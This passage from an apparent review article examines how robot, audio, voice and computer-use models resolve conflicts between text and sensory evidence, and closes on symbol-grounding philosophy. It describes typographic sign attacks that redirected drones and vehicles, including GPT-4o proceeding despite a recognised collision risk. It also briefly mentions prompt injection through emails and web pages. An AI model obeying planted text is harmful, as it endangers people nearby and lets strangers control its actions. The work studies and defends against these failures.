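| π0 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence that the outcome does not depend on the demonstrations alone. Both versions of SmolVLA have the same design and VLM, but in one the action expert had already learned from other robot tasks. With the background cue, this earlier training determined whether the policy always or never followed the cue. Yet SmolVLA rarely completed the requested task even when it did not follow the cue, so a policy that avoids a visual shortcut may still be unable to follow instructions.

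The size of the cue mattered in tests on a real robot. When only the colour of a cup indicated the task, SmolVLA never followed the colour over the instruction, and the version with an older VLM did so in 17.5% of trials. When a blue towel in the background also marked one of the tasks, the rates rose to 27.5% and 100%. Gerigk and colleagues trained only one policy per condition, but the pattern may explain why a small coloured square had so little effect. Repeating Xie and Alanwar's experiment with a colour that fills the whole background could test this explanation.

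Training can also make the visual cue harder to use. Gerigk and colleagues added a classifier to identify the task from the visual vectors, then trained the visual pathway to make the classifier fail. In the viewpoint test, π0 then stopped following the cue and completed the requested task in 48% of episodes, up from 0%. Classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the images, so the training had not removed that information.

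### Following the word but not the object

A robot can respond to an instruction and still fail to use what it sees. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks. They recorded where the gripper first closed, because a robot may choose the right object but still fail the task.

They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, and kept the instruction the same. Five of the VLAs closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and found the moved object in 42. Either the scene or the instruction could have caused these errors, because both pointed to the old position.

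To separate them, Zhang and colleagues kept each scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, one that had been somewhere else when the robot learned to pick it up. The gripper could now go to where the scene's usual task would take it, where the requested object had been in training, or where that object was now.

| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
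|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene. The three π policies mostly followed the instruction, but they moved to a place they had learned to associate with the object's name. This resembles the language prior in VLMs, except that the object's name suggests a place instead of a colour.

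The finding may also explain why π0.5 often completed neither task in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. The instruction could have sent the arm to a familiar place that no longer held the requested object. The robot could also have seemed to follow some instructions because the object happened to be in its usual place. The two studies used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5, so this remains a guess.

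### Does the robot know where the object is?

Zhang and colleagues then looked inside the policies for the moved object's location. In π0.5, the tokens of an object's name gave the object's image regions 6.4 times the average attention, even after it had moved. In the four other policies they measured, those regions got 0.8 to 1.5 times the average.

To test whether π0.5 uses this information, the researchers separately blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement. On the grounding route, image tokens take in information from the instruction, and the action expert reads those tokens. On the direct route, the action expert reads the instruction itself. The table shows where the gripper first closed in 200 episodes with moved objects. It leaves out closures on the requested object when that object had moved to another task's usual place, since the robot could have been repeating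 the movement for that other task.

| Change to π0.5 | Closed on moved object | Closed at its old place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Grounding route blocked | 0 | 112 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 |

Blocking the grounding route ended all successful reaches, so π0.5 had been using the object's visible location. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of successful reaches, so the memorised place had been overriding the visible location. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests do not reveal the conflict.

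π0.5's error is partly an arbitration failure. π0 made the same visible error for a different reason. Neither cut made π0 reach for the moved object in a way that met the stricter criterion, so it probably couldn't connect the object's name to its new position.

Zhang and colleagues turned these cuts into a correction. Let v be the direction of movement that π0.5 predicts, v_g the part that disappears when the image tokens can't read the object's name, and v_d the part that disappears without the direct route. The corrected prediction is

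v + 5v_g − v_d

This strengthens the influence of the object's visible location and removes the direct effect of the instruction. Across ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Increasing an instruction's influence on a policy can make the policy worse at following it. Fang and colleagues proposed amplifying the difference between a policy's movements with and without the instruction. This helped with the new instructions they tested, but it also amplifies movement towards any memorised place that the instruction triggers. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to π0.5, reaches to a moved can of alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes.

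### Why a policy can neglect either cue

Chen and colleagues attribute both kinds of shortcut to a lack of variety in the demonstrations. If each instruction always comes with the same scene and movement, a policy can select the movement from either the instruction or the scene and never has to combine them. In their 381 tests of π0.5 with changed scenes or instructions, the policy repeated familiar behaviour in 69% and at least roughly did what the change required in 27%. Vision still guided the arm. When they swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly, the robot adjusted to the shift but reached for the wrong object in all nine tests.

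Their experiment on a real robot provides causal evidence, which the coloured square did not. They trained policies on 400 demonstrations each, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaches. With objects in new positions, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the policy trained on four succeeded in 30. Including matching examples from different layouts in the same training step raised this to 35. By contrast, increasing the original LIBERO data from a quarter to the full set still left a gap of at least 34 points between ordinary tasks and those that required a new action.

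The variation also has to be visible. In one simulated version, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The instruction no longer determined the movement, and the image did not clearly show which movement was required.

Newer policies can overcome some habits from their training data. In one test, π0.7 had to put rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what it had learned. It did this much better than π0.5 and π0.6. Its developers had broadened the training data but had also changed the architecture and the prompts, so the result does not show which change helped.

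A general preference for text cannot explain these results, because policies with language backbones can ignore instructions completely. The training-data explanation best accounts for why models ignore either text or images: a model doesn't need the words when the scene predicts the movement, or the image when the words predict the answer or the place to reach. The architecture explanation adds that when either cue would be enough, the model tends to rely on the one it can already use more easily, which depends on its earlier training, its design and how prominent the cue is. That would explain why OpenVLA-OFT and π0 learned opposite shortcuts from LIBERO, and why a policy that already understood instructions never learned to use the coloured square.

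## Agents that act on cameras, microphones and other sensors

Someone can check a VLM's reading of a photograph before using it, but an agent acts on its own reading, and some mistakes, such as landing a drone on the wrong roof, can't be undone. Each action also determines what the sensors pick up next, so a first mistake can hide the evidence that would have corrected it. Anyone nearby can also put words into an agent's input by showing a sign to its camera or speaking near its microphone.

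### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

Typographic attacks on recognition use written words to change what a model calls an object. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether misleading signs could also change what an agent does. The agents used a vision-language model to interpret camera images and choose a command. In simulation, the signs redirected the agents in up to 72.8% of emergency drone landings, 81.8% of driving cases and 95.5% of drone searches for a police car. The paper's detailed results for the police car task show a rate of about 92%. On a small real vehicle using GPT-4o, the signs worked at least 87% of the time.

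The table shows what percentage of the time each model gave the output the sign called for. The first three rows use images the researchers had set aside for testing.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
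| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real vehicle, sign to the side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong output even when no sign was present, so adding the sign raised its rate of wrong outputs in driving by only 18 points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading, which would mean that an agent can become easier to mislead as its reading improves. Both models are now old, and the results don't show how current ones would perform.

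Written text did not always override visual evidence. GPT-4o stopped because it detected pedestrians crossing, despite two plainly worded signs telling the car to go on. In other cases it recognised the danger and went ahead anyway. On the real vehicle, it identified that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

New observations did not reliably correct the error either. In a simulated flight with continually changing views, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When a sign on the debris-covered roof said it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

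### When the voice contradicts the words

Speech carries words and perceptual evidence in the same signal. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) presents VoxParadox, a benchmark of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about synthetic recordings in which the words conflict with the perceptual evidence. In one recording, an elderly-sounding speaker claims to be a child, and the model must choose the speaker's likely age. The 12 models scored 6 to 31%, and on average they chose the answer stated in the words 64% of the time.

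Pang and colleagues then played the recordings backwards to seven of the models, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves properties such as pitch and loudness. One model, Audio Flamingo 3, improved from 17% to 39% accuracy, and it chose the answer suggested by the words 29% of the time, down from 69%. The words had therefore kept the model from using other evidence in the sound, but it still got most questions wrong without them, so it was also poor at interpreting that evidence.

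Audio Flamingo 2 scored highest. Its encoder learned by matching sounds to captions, while many other audio encoders learned from speech recognition, which rewards keeping the words and discarding the voice. Pang and colleagues suggest this difference in training as a possible reason for the higher score, which would fit the training-data explanation. But the model's scores varied widely, averaging 31% overall, with 99% on the speaker's gender and 0% on emotion.

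### Audio against text, and text against text

A voice assistant may also receive text that contradicts what the user just said, such as an outdated record. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) paired real recordings in eight languages with transcripts that each had one false detail, such as "five cats" when the speaker said "three cats". Billa warned the model in the prompt that the transcript might be wrong and told it to answer from the audio.

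In the control, an accurate transcript replaced the recording, so the model had to choose between two texts. The false claim, the question and the information about which source to trust stayed the same, so the control isolates the effect of receiving the true statement as sound instead of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript in 16.6% of conflicts with audio and 1.6% of conflicts with text. For GPT-4o, the rates were 23.2% and 0.9%. If the models had followed the false transcript over audio because they ignored the warning, they should have followed it in the control too.

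The control left out the 7% of items in which speech-recognition software got the crucial word wrong, and these may have been the hardest recordings. Leaving them out can't explain the gap, because even if Gemini had followed the false transcript in all of them, its rate on the rest would still have been about 10.6%.

The models may weigh audio badly or get weaker evidence from it, and the control does not show which. Billa argues that they weigh it badly, partly because Gemini answered 97.2% of questions correctly from audio alone, compared with 93.9% from the software's transcripts. But, as with images, a model can answer correctly from weak evidence. Measuring evidence strength, as Barua and colleagues did, would distinguish the two explanations.

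The rates varied greatly between models and languages (all in per cent):

| Model | Correct from audio alone | Followed false transcript, all languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 42.8 |
| Ultravox | 82.2 | 48.8 | 39.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 77.9 | 63.2 | 69.2 | 56.2 |

Billa also fine-tuned Ultravox on examples where the audio and text conflicted and the audio was right. Training only the connector between the audio encoder and the language backbone raised the rate at which the model followed the text on new kinds of conflict from 49% to 76%, whereas training the backbone lowered it to 26%. This suggests that the backbone largely determines whether the model follows text or audio. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on audio alone by about 25 points.

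### Hearing distress but acting on the words

Voice agents now make decisions during calls. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in three scenarios. Acting as emergency dispatchers, all four ended the call every time a crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong. They approved a bank transfer in 19 of 20 calls with a frightened customer, and signed up a sarcastic volunteer in 20 of 20 calls. When asked directly, three of the four systems could usually tell the emotional recordings from neutral ones with the same words.

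Each scenario had one basic script and five runs per system and condition, so these results are better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports a larger test of 28 systems on 183 scenarios. In each scenario, the words stay the same but the sound changes, which changes the correct action. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems could identify the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the protective hold that the rules require.

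The 28 systems carried out the routine request in 41% of cases where the sound called for protection, and took an unnecessary protective step in 12% of cases where it did not. The corresponding rates were 58% and 15% for a pipeline that transcribed the call and gave only the words to a language model. To see which systems used the sound, Mangla measured how much better each one did with the audio than with the transcript, and compared this with the same difference for the words-only pipeline. Only 11 of the 23 systems that could be tested this way passed.

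Mangla estimates that the four leading systems' average score would rise by 0.04 out of 1 if they heard perfectly, and by 0.28 if they made perfect use of what they heard. Some cues may have been unclear, because the recordings were synthetic and an AI judge that often disagreed with human raters approved most of them. In a separate check, though, listeners identified the intended cue 78% of the time.

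Relying on the words is often reasonable, because many questions about a recording concern only what someone said. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, compared original recordings with synthetic readings of the same words. The original recording added at most about one percentage point on questions about content. On questions about properties such as the speaker or emotion, it added 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but an average of only 10 for 19 open models.

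Training can improve a model's use of sound with little loss in its use of words if it also protects the use of words. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about how people spoke, with extra examples to keep its answers about content stable. Its accuracy on patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, rose from 34% to 78%, and its accuracy on content hardly changed. Without the extra examples, accuracy on content fell by 5.6 points.

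### Screenshots, page text and sensor readings

Computer-use agents often receive a screenshot together with a text version of the page, taken from its code or the description browsers provide for screen readers. The two can disagree, for example when a price changes after the software has captured the text. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one value in the text version and asked agents what the screen showed. The table gives the results for 120 web pages as percentages.

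| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Followed page text in conflict | Followed page text after reading the screenshot correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90 | 61 | 57 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92 | 51 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89 | 79 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85 | 77 | 71 |

The last column counts only pages that a model read correctly from the screenshot, so poor reading does not explain these errors. The errors also occurred without artificial edits. On live websites where the captured text had gone out of date, models followed the outdated text in up to 88% of cases. In tasks with several steps, one such error at the start nearly always led to failure, with agents recovering in at most 3% of cases.

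Both sources in these web tests consist of words, so the results show that models prefer the text channel, not that they prefer words to pictures. When asked about an icon or the type of a control, the more capable models mostly relied on the screenshot.

There is little evidence on telemetry, such as temperature or motion readings. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) reports that models accepted users' claims over correct sensor data when the readings came as numbers. The paper argues against explaining this as caution about faulty sensors, because such caution would apply whatever the format of the readings. The result also fits the evidence-strength explanation, because a column of numbers needs more interpretation than a sentence. Tests in which a written log or status label contradicts raw readings over time seem to be rare.

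### Testing agents with altered inputs

These errors are hard to see in ordinary success rates because the words and the sensor data usually agree. Testers can extend the image swap test to agents by swapping the sensor input and checking the action instead of the answer. In Mangla's study, three systems scored higher than the words-only pipeline but failed the test of whether they used the sound, so accuracy alone would have been misleading.

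Removing an input can show whether a model is able to use what remains. When speech was played backwards so that the words were lost, some models could still use the voice. Degrading an input should make an agent rely on it less, but the results are hard to interpret when the agent also needs that input to move. When Xie and Alanwar degraded a robot's camera images, its success at following swapped instructions fell from 97% to 11% because it could no longer guide its arm. They also recommend training data in which each input carries information that the others lack.

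These tests need cases where the text is right as well as cases where it is wrong. A test set with only false text would favour agents that ignore all text, even transcripts and documents that are more reliable than the sensor.

### Treating words in a scene as observations

An agent that sees a sign could record "a sign on this roof says it is safe to land" instead of "this roof is safe". The first statement leaves open who put the sign there and whether the sign is true. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that read emails and web pages and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions in that text.

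Billa's results suggest that telling a model what is wrong with a source can work better than telling it to ignore the source. On English and Japanese items, Gemini followed the false transcript 19% of the time with the usual warning, 8% when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 4% when told that someone had deliberately corrupted it. Telling it to transcribe the audio first raised the rate to 33%. The claim of corruption was true in this test, but the same claim about an accurate transcript could make a model discard good evidence.

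Filtering out all text would also cause problems, since vehicles need to read road signs and respond to workers who direct traffic. Users may also want an agent to follow written instructions, such as a recipe. A workable rule is that an agent can use words in a scene to inform a decision but cannot treat them alone as permission to act. Burbano and colleagues similarly argue that an agent must judge whether an instruction fits its surroundings and its mission.

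### Passing on how reliable a sensor is

To weight sources by reliability, an agent needs an estimate of how far to trust each one, which a bare sensor reading does not provide. "Obstacle at 4.2 metres, give or take 0.1" is more useful than "obstacle at 4.2 metres" because a later component can use the margin of error to decide how much a conflicting claim should count. Even with this estimate, a language model may not use it well. The VLMs in Xie and Alanwar's ruler experiment adjusted too little to differences in reliability, so it may be better to do the weighting in ordinary software.

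The closest evidence from agents concerns the strength of a cue. Mangla added a written description of the caller's voice to the prompt, including how intense the emotion was. On emotional calls, this raised scores by 0.07 to 0.18 more than a bare label such as "frightened" did. When the prompt also stated what to do about such a caller, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on 83% of the emotional calls that had lacked a rule, up from 40%.

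These figures are upper limits, because the descriptions came from the instructions used to generate the voices. When the model wrote its own description first, its score rose by only 0.03. A real detector would also make mistakes, and putting its output into words could make an agent trust it too much. According to *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of recordings of speakers who were not in pain, so giving more weight to the voice can also cause false alarms.

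### Checking a claim before acting on it

Before acting on a verbal claim, an agent can compare it with a measurement, for example by checking the distance to an obstacle when a sign says the way is clear. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, L the loss from acting on a false claim, and d the probability that the check catches one. Let c be the cost of the check, f the probability that it wrongly rejects a true claim, and r the cost of such a rejection. The check is worth making if

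pdL > c + (1 − p)fr

Suppose p = 0.01, d = 0.9, c = 1, f = 0.05 and r = 20. If a false claim would cause a loss of 1,000, the left side is 9 and the right side is about 2, so the agent should check. If the loss would be only 100, the left side falls to 0.9 and the check is not worthwhile. If strangers can place the words, however, p may be much higher where a mistake would do the most damage.

Zhang and colleagues compared four safeguards for computer-use agents. One made the agent look at the screen again when its two sources disagreed, and it was the only safeguard that reduced both task errors and actions based on the wrong source. Instructions in the prompt did not prevent wrong actions, and a stricter check that required evidence from both sources made agents refuse more often.

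Page text is often the better source, even though discarding it would avoid some of these conflicts. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field that takes over 100 lines of page code but only a few lines in the description for screen readers. The description also gives the agent a stable way to refer to the field. Such descriptions have gaps, which *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) recommends using pixels to fill. When the sources disagree, the agent should take a fresh measurement or ask a person, since the first measurement may be wrong.

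## What the evidence implies for grounding

An agent can check a sign against a distance sensor only if it can connect the words on the sign to what the sensor measures. Grounding is this connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Philosophers and AI researchers debated whether a system could get grounding from text long before anyone tested models on cue conflicts. Those tests resolve only part of the debate.

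### Can symbols learned from text have meaning?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning of their own, and not only for the people who read them. The programs he discussed followed rules for manipulating symbols by their shape. He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, but someone with no first language would only go from one meaningless string to the next, even with access to all of Chinese literature.

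Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A system first forms iconic representations, which are copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. These let it compare one horse with another. It then learns categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from other things, and attaches the name "horse" to them. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, the system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Harnad suggested neural networks for learning the features, and proposed a behavioural test of whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

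Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the grounding problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to convey. Text contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies well enough to impersonate that islander. It can make small talk, but when the other islander needs a weapon against a bear and has only some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words to objects.

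Language models now often give plausible answers to such practical questions, so the prediction about performance has held up poorly. That does not necessarily refute the argument, because Bender and Koller hold that the octopus's messages make sense only because the islander reads meaning into them. But the argument applies only to systems trained on text alone, or on text and photographs with nothing to link them. It does not apply to a VLM trained on captioned images, because Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with grounding data.

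Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference to objects. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a pheromone used by intelligent ants. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so the objects can't determine the concept. Its relations to other concepts determine it instead. For example, people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model has part of the meaning if its internal states stand in similar relations to one another, and it can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. In support, they cite a text-only model that recovered much of the geometry of colour space. On this view, senses enrich meanings that already exist, much as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept of water.

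Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree with Harnad that a symbol needs a connection to the world, but not that the system needs senses or a body. They argue that linking a word to a sensory representation only connects one internal state to another, which leaves open how either comes to be about anything. In a later essay for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for what they call referential grounding:

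- The internal state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

Text can satisfy the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned of it from others, and a language model adds one more link to that chain. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can satisfy the second, because success then depends on how the world is. They argue that CLIP, trained only to match images with captions, has no such standard of truth. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either if the robot's successes and failures never influence the model's training. They regard VLAs as more promising because their training links perception, action and success. But many VLAs learn by imitation, so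 success influences them only through the demonstrations.

Researchers still disagree about grounding. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts referential grounding as the right notion but considers the problem unsolved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

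### Three claims about a model that can see

A statement that a VLM is "grounded" can mean at least three things:

1. **Linkage:** the model has perceptual representations tied to words.
2. **Influence:** those representations affect its answers.
3. **Correction:** they can correct a word that is false of the scene.

A successful probe isn't enough to show even linkage, because a model can encode visual information that it can't put into words. Correct answers to questions about images are better evidence of both linkage and influence, as long as the answers can't be guessed from the wording of the questions. Testing correction requires a cue conflict, in which the image and the text disagree.

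LLaVA-NeXT-7B shows that a model can have linkage and influence but mostly lack correction. It answered most of Deng and colleagues' photograph questions correctly from the image alone, but a false description usually misled it until they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. That is too few to teach a model to recognise everyday objects from scratch, so before the fine-tuning it had probably learned to link images with words but not to use those links to reject a false sentence.

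The robot policy π0.5 had a similar problem with a stored association. It could connect an object's name to its visible location, but usually reached for the old position after researchers moved the object.

Adding a camera therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will stop overweighting text, nor would it settle the philosophical dispute. Harnad rejected the idea that connecting a symbol system to peripheral devices is enough to ground it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reconstructs a stronger view, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a symbol-manipulating system does not understand Chinese even with cameras and microphones. Piantadosi and Hill hold that some meaning was already present before the camera was added. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, whether the camera helps ground the system depends on how training used its input.

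None of the four accounts discusses cue conflicts, but each has implications for a model that repeats a false caption despite a clear image:

| Account | What gives a word meaning | What the error would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | A link to learned features that pick out the thing | The model fails the behavioural test when a caption is present |
| Bender and Koller | A link to what speakers intend to convey | Little, since a reader can understand a false caption and believe it |
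| Piantadosi and Hill | Relations among internal states | Perception plays a weak part in the word's role, but other parts may be intact |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information about the thing, and selection for carrying it | The model may be misrepresenting the scene, which would require it to represent something |

The error is most damaging on Harnad's account. In the system he proposed, rules and sensory representations both constrain the use of symbols, and the sensory constraints are primary. A model that lets a caption override a clear image has the sensory representations but does not give them priority.

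On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the error also raises a question about what the model's internal states represent. If captions and images almost always agree in training, a state that leads to the answer "dog" is useful both as a sign that a dog is present and as a sign that someone wrote "dog". Training then does little to favour one function over the other. The two functions differ when the text is false, so training on such examples might change what the state represents as well as how much weight the model gives it. This goes beyond what Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, but it would make the training-data explanation relevant to meaning.

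### Words as indices into a shared codebook

Xie and Alanwar propose that a word works like an index into a codebook, a lookup table that a community shares and maintains. When someone says "car", speaker and listener each look up their own content for the word, which comes from their senses. The word itself contains no description of a car. The content differs from person to person, and one study Xie and Alanwar cite found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who tended to assume that others shared their own.

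Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a language model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine, but it has to infer an entry's content from its neighbours. Xie and Alanwar compare this to the knowledge of people born blind, who largely agree with sighted people about animals' shape, texture and size but differ from them most about colour.

The proposal combines part of Piantadosi and Hill's position with part of Harnad's, since relations come from text and content from the senses. It fits "banana" better than "postage stamp", whose meaning depends little on how stamps look. It can also describe errors caused by the language prior. A model that calls a purple banana yellow has used the relation between "banana" and "yellow" instead of the object's appearance.

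Xie and Alanwar recommend using language only for a model's input and output, and keeping it out of the internal representation. They point out that some patients with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's minds. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while the senses take in an estimated billion, so a system that converted everything it perceived into words would lose most of it. They also cite V-JEPA 2, a model trained mainly on video. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories without a language backbone, and picked up and placed objects with 65 to 80% success, depending on the object.

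Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that reasoning outside language is harder to audit. If an agent writes out its reasoning, a reviewer may see that it recognised a likely collision and went ahead because of a sign, which the reviewer could not read from a sequence of vectors. However, written reasoning can also omit what decided the answer. For communication between agents, Xie and Alanwar would allow a code other than human language only if a person can still audit it.

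The cue-conflict results only weakly support the recommendation to move language to the boundary. Xie and Alanwar themselves attribute the neglect of an input to the training data and to the head start of a competing input, not to language as such. The move would remove neither cause, and a model that reasons in vectors could still learn to treat every caption as correct.

### When deference to text counts against grounding

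People also defer to words, often rightly. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" correctly, because other people can tell them apart. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the prevailing view in the philosophy of language is that speakers often refer to things without direct contact, through a division of labour or a chain of earlier uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference from the community in much the same way. If deference helps give words their reference, a model's deference to text can't by itself show that its words lack grounding.

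Words can even change what people remember seeing. In experiments that Xie and Alanwar review, people redrew two circles joined by a bar as eyeglasses or as a dumbbell, depending on the label they were given. Viewers of a filmed car crash who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" later remembered broken glass that was not in the film. These errors don't show that people didn't know what "glass" refers to.

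The objection is right that following text does not by itself show a lack of grounding. A model that trusts a radiology report may be relying on someone who examined the original scan. But in both memory experiments, people answered after the picture or film was gone, while a VLM usually still has the image. When people can see what they are being asked about, a conflicting word often only slows them down, as in the Stroop test, and they tend to rely more on the more reliable source.

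Deferring to experts about the words "elm" and "beech" works only if someone in the community can tell the trees apart. An agent with the only current view of a scene is in the expert's position. If it repeats a caption instead of reporting what its camera shows, nobody has checked the caption against the scene.

Deference to text counts against grounding in the scene when a model defers regardless of what the scene shows. The clearest case would be a model that identifies an object correctly without text but repeats an unsupported claim about it as readily when the claim is false as when it is true. It would do this even with a sharp image and a question about what is visible. Its perceptual representations would have no effect on how it uses the object's name in that setting. The name could still have meaning through testimony or its relations to other words, as colour words do for people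 born blind.

To distinguish overweighting text from reasonable reliance on it, researchers could keep the text fixed while changing the image, its sharpness and the stated reliability of the writer. Reasonable reliance should increase when the image is blurred or the writer is reliable, and decrease when the image is sharp or the writer could not know what it shows. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed true and false descriptions equally often, so it seems to have relied on the text regardless of the scene. GPT-4o was more selective. In Billa's audio experiment, a warning of deliberate corruption reduced Gemini's reliance on the text, which therefore depended partly on the source.

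The text should also come from a third party instead of the user, because a model that has learned to agree with users may give a false answer even when its perceptual representations could have corrected the text.
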